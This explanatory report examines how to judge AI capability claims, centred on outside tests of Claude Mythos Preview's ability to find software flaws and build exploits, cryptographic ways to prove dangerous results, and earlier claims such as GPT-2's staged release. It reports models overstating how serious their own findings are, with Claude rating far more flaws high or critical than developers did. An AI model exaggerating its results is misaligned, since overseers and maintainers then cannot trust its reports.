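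Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as misinformation. This counts against the suspicion that labs can use distant dangers to distract people from present ones. However, the experiments measured worry, and people who become more worried about AI may not change how they use it or how they vote.

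Evidence about buyers is much thinner. Researchers could directly test the accusation that warnings are advertising by showing two groups of corporate customers the same model and test results, but warning only one group how dangerous the model is. If that group offered to pay more, the warning would have worked as an advertisement. The effect might well differ between kinds of customer.

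## What did outside tests of Mythos show?

Outside tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in widely used software and was much better than other models at turning flaws into working attacks. Its lead at finding flaws was smaller and depended on how much help the other models got. The tests didn't settle whether a public release would have been dangerous, because none included a well-defended target.

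Anthropic made four claims about Mythos in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, along with thousands of other serious flaws. The paper also reported that Mythos could build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system, and that it did so far better than earlier models. Given a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic's fourth claim, based on the other three, was that a general release would help attackers unless defenders could repair their software first.

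More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld their details and published cryptographic commitments for some of them. Outsiders could examine only a few repaired examples. Much of the early argument was about two of these, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

### Does Mythos find unknown flaws?

The people who have to repair the flaws Mythos finds are best placed to judge it. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It attributes 271 of them, all fixed in one release, to Mythos, and rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third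 of them also with Mythos.

Mozilla had built a system for this work before it got Mythos. The system tells a model where to look, requires a repeatable test to prove each suspected flaw, and removes duplicates. Fixes had already risen to 60 to 70 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using publicly available models such as Opus 4.6. The jump in April suggests that Mythos made a large difference, but Mozilla didn't publish a comparison in which an older model searched the same code with the same effort.

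The result looks very different for curl, a tool that transfers data on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code in May and sent the project a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he allowed that it might do better on other software.

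Several other AI tools had examined curl first, and their reports had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A later scanner finds fewer flaws even if it is just as good. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each scanner finds half of those that remain. The first finds 50, but the sixth finds only one or two. Firefox is also far larger and more complicated than curl, and Mozilla put much more work into its search than went into the single scan of curl.

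However, curl still had flaws for Mythos to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the project's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The oldest dated from 2001, and the security company AISLE had found it with its own AI system. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg. The May scan clearly didn't show that curl was nearly free of flaws, though it would be unfair to expect one scan to match what many researchers found over most of a year.

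Anthropic's later results on curl were also mixed. In September one of its researchers used a new scanner to find a high-severity flaw, among the worst in curl for years. In November the project received 45 vulnerability reports from the same scanner. Curl's developers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought the reports were good but classed bugs as vulnerabilities much too often. He noted that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic hasn't said which model the scanner uses, so these results can't be attributed to Mythos.

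The total number of flaws Mythos has found is much less certain than the Firefox figure. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 and found that 1,726, or 90.8 per cent, were real. At the same rate, about 19,200 of the other 21,119 would be real. But Anthropic was having the flaws that looked most serious checked first, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

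The first claim is therefore true. Mythos found many previously unknown flaws in important software, and people outside Anthropic confirmed and fixed many of them.

### Can it turn flaws into working attacks?

AISI, the UK government's testing institute, assessed Mythos in two ways. First, it gave the model short security puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

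The second test was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete the attack on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment.

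AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10, the same rate as the version of Mythos that caused alarm in April.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about 27 per cent of such tests, and six times or more in about 26 per cent. GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos could therefore be equally good at this task and have got these scores by chance. But only Mythos completed the second network, which suggests a real difference.

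AISI's networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They had no defenders watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

Two academic benchmarks measured the step from flaw to exploit more directly. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the fix for each, and tries to build exploits. Programs score the results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos took full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any flaw when given the same tools and instructions. One did so with two flaws, but only with the help of a proprietary system.

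ExploitGym is a broader test, with 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, about 17 per cent, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The testers switched off some standard protections, which made the task easier for every model. Anthropic ran the Claude models in both benchmarks, so it was reporting on its own product, but ExploitBench's academic team checked the results and transcripts for that test.

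These results support the second claim if "working attacks" means attacks on known flaws or weakly defended systems. They don't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Even Mozilla's high-severity flaws weren't finished attacks, because an intruder usually has to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla also found many attempts in its search records that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked.

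### Could other models find the same flaws?

AISLE quickly disputed that Mythos was far ahead. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight small or inexpensive models the section of code containing the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight recognised it. Only one fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it, even though AISLE had included a hint about what to consider.

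A critic then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE followed up by running six models on the repaired code three times each, and published the results. Only one model correctly called the code safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. All six had recognised the original flaw in every run, but some would apparently have called the code vulnerable whether or not it had the flaw.

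Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code that each do one job), and 10 of them are flawed. A model flags all 10, but also 5 per cent of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the 10 flawed functions, it gets a perfect score. If it searches the whole program, it reports about 510 flaws, of which about 500 don't exist. Many real flaws also depend on how distant parts of a program work together, so a model looking at one function may not have the information it needs.

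Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each of the two flaws, and each model had eight attempts per file to find the vulnerability. None of the 80 attempts identified either flaw completely, though some pointed to the right function. When Semgrep narrowed the task to that function, the three leading commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time but did much worse on the OpenBSD one.

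Another company, Vidoc Security, got better results with two of the same models by changing how they searched. It had the model divide each file into sections, then ran a separate copy on each. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, whereas it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in a cryptography library every time, but only came close on two other examples. Vidoc had chosen files it knew contained flaws, and didn't try to build exploits.

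AISLE's next test came closer to a real search. It built a simple scanner that used a very cheap model to examine about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the scanner produced hundreds of findings. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD developer confirmed at least one of them. In separate tests on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, most of the cheap models found it in at least two of three attempts. AISLE didn't report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw this way.

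In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two models that can run on a home computer. One model produced 30 findings, but only one was real, and it wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. The same model then found that flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the relevant file, so the first miss had been bad luck. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to five. A better system can therefore make a weak model much more useful.

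XBOW, which sells automated security testing, ran its own comparison of Mythos with other models. Its *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls Mythos "a major advance" that was substantially better at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read source code. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the results, Mythos was weaker at confirming that an exploit worked and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. The curl developers had a similar complaint about Anthropic's reports.

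By August, Mythos had done badly on at least one kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on web flaws that let one user open another user's records. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws (14 per cent) and ranked 15th of 17 on that measure, while the newer Claude Opus 5 found 38 per cent. However, Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that also searched for many other kinds of flaw, and Semgrep judged its answers by a different method. The surrounding software can matter more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three systems as with the worst.

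The third claim is therefore true of building exploits and less clearly true of finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also separates the two abilities and calls Mythos a major advance in exploit development. In April, public models could recognise some of Anthropic's best examples, but nobody had shown that they could match Mythos across the whole process, from search to working exploit. GPT-5.5 equalled the first AISI result within weeks, so even a real lead didn't last long.

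### What does each real flaw cost?

Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The search that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which search would find it. A fairer estimate of the cost of finding it is therefore closer to $20,000, though that money also paid for the other findings.

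AISLE spent less than $100 on computing for its scans of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and all the related tests. That looks about 200 times cheaper, but it leaves out the work of checking the findings. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs two hours per finding, each check costs $200. That comes to about $222 for each real flaw if nine findings in ten are real, but $6,000 if only one in 30 is, as in clearbluejar's first run. Finding flaws with a cheap model can therefore be expensive unless a filter first removes most of the false alarms.

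Mythos isn't always the best value. XBOW reportedly judged that GPT-5.5, which costs much less to run, was probably the better choice for most security work. Vidoc Security scanned files with public models for less than $30 each, though it already knew which files to choose.

### Would releasing it have been dangerous?

The slow pace of repairs is the best argument for Anthropic's caution. By 22 May the company had sent 1,596 reports to the affected software's maintainers, who had completed only 97 fixes, or about 6 per cent. Attackers with access to Mythos could have searched for the same flaws while most were still unfixed, and could have built exploits with less expertise than before. Anthropic says its engineers without security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

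However, keeping Mythos private could prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't already do with other models. Public models were finding serious flaws before April, and *curl up 2026 summary* says that anyone with some time and curiosity could now do so. Fort worried that Anthropic's message would discourage companies from using the tools they already had. After GPT-5.5 appeared, attackers mainly lacked Mythos's greater skill at building exploits.

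The fourth claim was a reasonable judgement in April, but the tests didn't prove it. They measured what a model could do in a laboratory. The danger also depends on how many attackers would use the model, how well their targets are defended and how quickly defenders fix their software. Evidence about real attacks after similar models became public would be more useful than another benchmark.

### Who ran the tests?

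Anthropic had an interest in impressive results, but most of its critics had commercial interests too. AISLE's product works with many companies' models, so AISLE benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called Mythos marketing hype and relied mainly on AISLE's research, reportedly advises AISLE. These interests don't make anyone's results false, but results that go against a tester's own interest are especially believable, and almost every tester published some.

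| Tester | Interest | Result that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic | Sell access to Mythos | Mythos couldn't build a working exploit for some of the flaws it found |
| AISI | Sells nothing, but needs labs to give it access | Mythos at first failed the second simulated network |
| Fort at AISLE | Sells a security system that can use many models | Most small models raised false alarms on repaired code |
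| Vidoc Security | Sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws | Public models only came close on two examples |
| Semgrep | Sells its own system for checking code | Its test couldn't separate Mythos from the software around it |
| Ziegler at XBOW | Sells security testing and got early access from Anthropic | Mythos was weaker at confirming exploits |
| Mozilla | Worked with Anthropic and wants a reputation for security | Firefox had hundreds of unknown flaws |
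| Stenberg | Has led curl for almost 30 years | Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 |

### Questions to ask about any capability announcement

The disagreements over Mythos came mostly from people testing different things and describing them in the same words. A reader can avoid much of this confusion by asking:

- What exactly did the model do? Finding a flaw, confirming it and attacking a system with it are separate abilities.
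- How much help did it get? A model that receives the right page of code hasn't shown that it can search a whole program.
- How many attempts did it make, and what did all of them cost, including the failures?
- How many real flaws did it miss, and how many of its findings were false? A tester needs a known set of flaws to answer the first part.
- Who checked the findings, and how did they choose which ones to check?
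- Did the other models get the same tools, time and instructions?
- Which version did the testers use? AISI's results for Mythos improved considerably between two versions with the same name.
- Which real-world obstacles did the test leave out?
- Who gains if people believe the result, and has anyone with a different interest repeated it?

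## How can a lab prove a capability without giving it away?

A lab can use cryptography to prove that it has one dangerous result without publishing it. Proving that its model can produce such results reliably is harder and usually takes an outside tester.

The best evidence of a dangerous capability is often the dangerous thing itself. If Larkfield published the exact flaw that its model found in water-treatment software, it would convince every engineer and help every attacker. If it publishes nothing, people have to take its word. In June 2026 Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was doing this with the flaws Mythos had found, and summed up the company's answer as "trust us". There are several options in between:

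| Method | What it proves | What it gives away | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the dangerous result | The result is real | Everything | Nobody, if readers can check it |
| Publish a cryptographic commitment (a code that fixes a hidden document) | Once opened, that the lab had this document when the code appeared | Almost nothing until then | The lab, until it opens the document |
| Publish a zero-knowledge proof | The lab has a result with certain exact properties | That such a result exists | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software |
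| Publish a harmless result that needs the same skill | The result is real | Nothing dangerous, if the lab chooses well | The lab, about how it got the result |
| Take a sealed test (secret tasks set by an outsider) | How often the model succeeds on those tasks | A score | The evaluator |
| Ask a government agency to confirm the result | Officials think the result is real | That there is something to find | The agency |

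### How a commitment works

Suppose Larkfield wants to be able to show later that it knew about the water-treatment flaw today.

1. It writes a report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. It adds a long random string to the end of the file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one letter of the file would produce a completely different code.
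4. After engineers have repaired the flaw, it publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the codes.

The random string prevents guessing. If the file contained only a sentence naming which of a program's 10,000 parts had the flaw, an attacker could hash all 10,000 possible sentences in less than a second and see which one matched. A random 128-bit string gives each sentence about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions, far too many to try.

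Larkfield also can't swap in a different file later, because the new file would need to have the same code. With the 224-bit version of SHA-3, finding any two files with the same code takes about 2¹¹² attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 165 million years.

### How many has Anthropic opened?

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 such codes. The hidden files included attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software. The researchers admitted that the codes didn't show what was in the files, which "could be empty". They promised to replace each code with a link to its file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developer.

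On 17 July the post still showed all 15 as codes. That didn't necessarily break the promise, since a flaw reported on 7 April wouldn't have been due until 20 August. But one of the flaws had been public since the day of the announcement, 101 days earlier, and its report was still shown only as a code.

Anthropic has since built a much larger public ledger of commitments, which held 7,349 codes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger's front page gives no total for those opened, but it lists at least 98 findings with public security advisories. The ledger's codes are longer than those in the April post, so readers can't match the original 15 to its entries by comparing codes.

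Other opened findings may have no advisory. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries in early September, of which 202 were marked as fixed and appear to have been open. If those have stayed open, Anthropic had opened at least 2.7 per cent of its commitments by November. Anthropic has a good reason to keep most of the rest closed, because they concern flaws that developers haven't repaired. It knew of repairs for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by then.

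The dates in the ledger also aren't always reliable. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) describes a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, and dates the commitment to 28 March. But the document behind the code contains a creation date of 14 May, so Anthropic can't have computed the code before then. Botan's developers had already released their repair on 6 April, so the code can't show that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the repair came out. The developers could better confirm that, because according to the same page they acknowledged Anthropic's report on 27 March.

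Anthropic warns that a listed date can be earlier than the code, but a commitment is good evidence of timing only from the moment someone outside the lab could have copied it.

### Opening only the winners

Suppose Larkfield publishes 100 codes, each for a report of a suspected flaw. Engineers find that five of the flaws are real, and Larkfield reveals only those five reports. The cryptography works, but because the lab chose which reports to reveal, readers see a model that was right five times out of five, when it was actually right five times out of 100.

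With predictions, this trick needs no skill. Five coin tosses can come out in 32 ways, so someone who publishes a code for each can later open the one that came true and appear to have predicted every toss. Real software flaws are much harder to find by luck, so Larkfield's five reports would at least prove that it knew of five flaws, though not how many false alarms came with them.

A lab can close most of this loophole by announcing how many commitments it has made, setting a deadline for opening each one, and agreeing that readers should count any left unopened as a failure. If some documents have to stay secret for longer, an outsider could choose a few at random and inspect them privately. If only half of Larkfield's 100 reports were correct, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be correct would be about 1 in 1,700, so a perfect result would be strong evidence that most of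 the reports were correct.

In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a code from the ledger, so readers can count the ones it hasn't opened. But if it withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the code, the date and that the entry was withdrawn. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than the 202 fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the findings it had checked were real.

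The withdrawals alone don't disprove that claim. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if an edit to the report changes its code. But it also withdraws one when it retracts a finding, and readers can't tell which reason applies.

Deadlines have been a problem too. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found ten unopened entries that had passed the 90-day limit in Anthropic's disclosure policy. The policy also allows extensions and a 45-day wait after a repair, so it is hard to say exactly when an entry is late. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these counts.

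Outsiders have already used the ledger to test one of Anthropic's claims. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's developers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the developers.

### Proving a result while keeping it secret

A commitment proves little until the lab opens it, but a zero-knowledge proof can immediately convince people that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret.

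Suppose Maya has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Tom. Tom puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Maya tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Tom can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern versions of this proof replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check by computer.

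Google used a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026 for a result about quantum computers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more efficient way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. The attack needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. No existing quantum computer can run it, but a future attacker could use the design. The proof lets other people verify the estimates without seeing the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the attack (Google Research, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

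The proof covers a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. According to Symbolic Software (2026), it shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve for 9,024 test inputs. The attack consists largely of repeating this addition. A calculation picks inputs that look random, so Google couldn't simply choose ones its circuit handled correctly. A circuit that was wrong for one input in 1,000 would pass a random test of this size only about once in 8,300 attempts. The proof doesn't cover Google's estimate that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes, because that also depends on the machine's speed.

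Readers also have to trust the software that produces the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's code to fake a proof that it had a much better circuit than Google's. This was about two weeks after Google's own proof. Google fixed the code, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But during those two weeks, anyone who found the same bugs could have faked a proof too.

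PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had publicly reproduced and improved the hidden circuits by 2 June. This is good evidence that Google's claim was true. It also suggests that keeping the design secret delayed others by only about two months, perhaps because they knew from the proof that a better design existed.

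A lab could use Google's method for an attack that its model had found, although Google's own claim wasn't about an AI model. For example, the lab might prove that it has a file that crashes a particular version of a web browser. A computer can check that claim exactly, since the browser either crashes or doesn't.

A claim like "Our model can break into most company networks" is much harder to prove with a zero-knowledge proof. Someone would have to define "most" and "break into" and specify the networks. The lab would then have to prove that its model had worked through all the tasks, which would take an enormous amount of extra computing for a large model. Even then, the proof wouldn't show whether the lab had trained the model on those tasks or picked them because the model did well on them. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best suited to a finished result that fits an exact description.

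### Results that anyone can check

A lab can avoid much of this difficulty by demonstrating a similar skill on a harmless task, such as proving a difficult theorem. In a computer-checked proof, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, so nobody has to trust the lab or the model.

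People still need to read the theorem, because the program can't check whether the theorem matches the announcement. For example, a theorem about "every number that is both even and odd" is true whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist. Reading the theorem and its definitions is usually much quicker than checking the whole argument by hand.

Proofs show mathematical ability, which may not carry over to other work. A model that proves a famous theorem might still be poor at breaking into a computer network.

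Cryptography is a closer match to a dangerous skill. Anthropic has published attacks that Claude found on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Researchers often test their methods on ciphers weakened by removing some of the scrambling steps, because this doesn't endanger anyone's data. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Claude also found an attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, so an expert can check it by running it. But the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect systems in use, so the companies couldn't publish them in the same way.

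### Sealed tests and official confirmation

In a sealed test, an outside evaluator sets tasks that the lab hasn't seen, runs the model and publishes only the results. Suppose the national cyber agency prepares 40 copies of imitation water-treatment software and hides a flaw in 20 of them. Larkfield's model finds 18 of the flaws and raises false alarms about three of the sound copies. The agency can report that the model found 90 per cent of the flaws, with a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, without revealing anything about real waterworks. These rates show how often the model fails, which a single impressive result would not.

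The evaluator could also publish a hash of the tasks and the marking scheme beforehand, to show that it didn't change them after seeing the answers. The evaluator should either run the model on its own computers or use each task only once, because a lab that runs the test on its own servers can read the tasks. Flaws hidden for the test may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score might exaggerate the model's performance on real software.

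Anthropic supports its claims about Mythos partly by citing AISI, which tested a similar skill on simulated networks without putting any real company at risk. Readers have to trust that an evaluator like this is competent and independent.

A government agency can also examine the real result in secret and confirm it, as Britain's cyber agency did with the December discovery. This works even when publishing any detail would be dangerous, but officials may want to alarm or reassure the public, which may bias what they say. Confirmation is more convincing if several governments examine the evidence separately and agree.

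### What a valid result leaves out

Even a valid result doesn't show how a lab got it. Suppose two labs each publish a correct proof of an equally hard theorem. One lab's model solved nine of the ten problems it tried, without help. The other lab's model solved one in 1,000, after ten mathematicians had spent a month suggesting approaches. The two proofs could look equally impressive, but only the first lab has a model it could sell to solve such problems reliably.

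Published examples can be highly selective. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, and it chose 40 that looked promising. It built working attacks for more than half of those, and the researchers wrote up two. That is a good success rate, but nobody could have learned it from the two write-ups alone.

Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos found and combined the browser flaws by itself, but that staff then worked with it to make some of the attacks more serious. One of the finished attacks could take deep control of a visitor's computer from a web page. When Anthropic opens that file, the code will prove that the attack existed in April, but not how much of it the model did.

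The amount of computing used for a discovery is just as hard to see from outside. The Next Web reports that Claude's two main cryptographic discoveries cost about $100,000 each, but the attacks would look the same if they had cost $100 or $10 million. The cost affects how worried people should be, because a government or a large criminal group could afford $100,000 but a teenager could not.

A lab could fill in much of this by committing to its plans as well as its results. Before starting, Larkfield could publish a hash of a file listing the problems, the computing budget and the rules for human help. Afterwards it would publish the file itself and report every attempt, including the failures. Larkfield could still have practised in secret and announced only a plan it expected to succeed, so the records would be more convincing if an outside evaluator chose the problems and kept the logs.

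## How have earlier capability claims held up?

Claims that came with finished work, such as a written proof, have mostly held up, but several famous scores and demonstrations showed less than the headlines suggested. Warnings of danger have taken the longest to confirm or refute. In 2019 OpenAI correctly predicted several ways people would misuse text generators, but most of the misuse came years later and with much better models than the one it held back.

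### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI didn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release" there, although many later accounts, including The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, attribute it to the company.

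Outsiders could run the small version and read samples OpenAI had picked by hand from the large one. The company was fairly open about the model's weaknesses. It wrote that a good sample usually took a few tries, that about half the attempts failed even on familiar subjects, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. But people without the full model couldn't test how useful it would be to a propagandist.

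OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could check for misuse before each release. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The full model followed on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

During those nine months, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing code to do it. Most seemed to have little technical skill. The researchers thought media coverage of GPT-2's launch had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They also warned that governments would be much harder to observe.

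OpenAI's research partners showed that GPT-2 could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute adapted it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model.

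The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, or that delaying its release had worked. The delay is a weaker explanation for the lack of misuse in later months, because others were catching up. A student in Munich copied GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result, while students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other groups had released larger models than GPT-2.

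People still draw opposite lessons from the GPT-2 episode. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls it the start of a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". He notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the 2019 announcement before moving to Anthropic. At the time, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the caution, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release did little good because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also staged the release of a text generator, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

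Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, reviewed the predictions five years later. Every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems, and the effects so far seemed smaller than he had expected. OpenAI had also missed what he considered probably the most disruptive use, producing low-grade content for money. Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $50,000 to $250, so no lab could have kept the technology scarce for long. Clark had co-founded Anthropic by then and had little to gain from admitting that he had misjudged a danger, which makes his account more credible. Little of the predicted misuse appeared in 2019, but anyone who concluded from this that it never would was also wrong.

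### Four headlines that went too far

In December 2023 Google published a video in which a person seemed to talk to its Gemini model while drawing, doing a magic trick and holding up objects. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Gemini had responded to still images and typed prompts, not to live video or speech. In one scene Gemini appeared to invent a geography game, but a person had typed in the rules along with examples of right and wrong guesses. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reported that Hsiao called the video "completely real" and said the company had only shortened parts of it. Gemini did produce the answers, but the conversation viewers thought they were watching did not take place.

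Google had explained the method on the day it published the video. Its explanation, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), shows that Gemini mistook a photograph of a fist for someone knocking on a door, but recognised rock, paper, scissors when given pictures of all three hand shapes together and a hint that this was a game. Many of the video's 1.6 million viewers probably never saw the explanation. In September 2024, after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, Google unlisted the video but left it available alongside the explanation. The watchdog didn't rule on whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

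OpenAI's first score for its reasoning model o3 was misleading in a different way, because it could have been accurate and still have misled customers about the product they would get. In December 2024 the company said o3 had solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished problems compiled by Epoch AI. No other model had solved more than about 2 per cent. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing on each problem. Epoch tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. That version was smaller than the one OpenAI had demonstrated, and the company may also have used better supporting software or a different selection of problems in its own test.

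OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch was still preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch's lower score is especially believable because it went against the interests of Epoch's funder.

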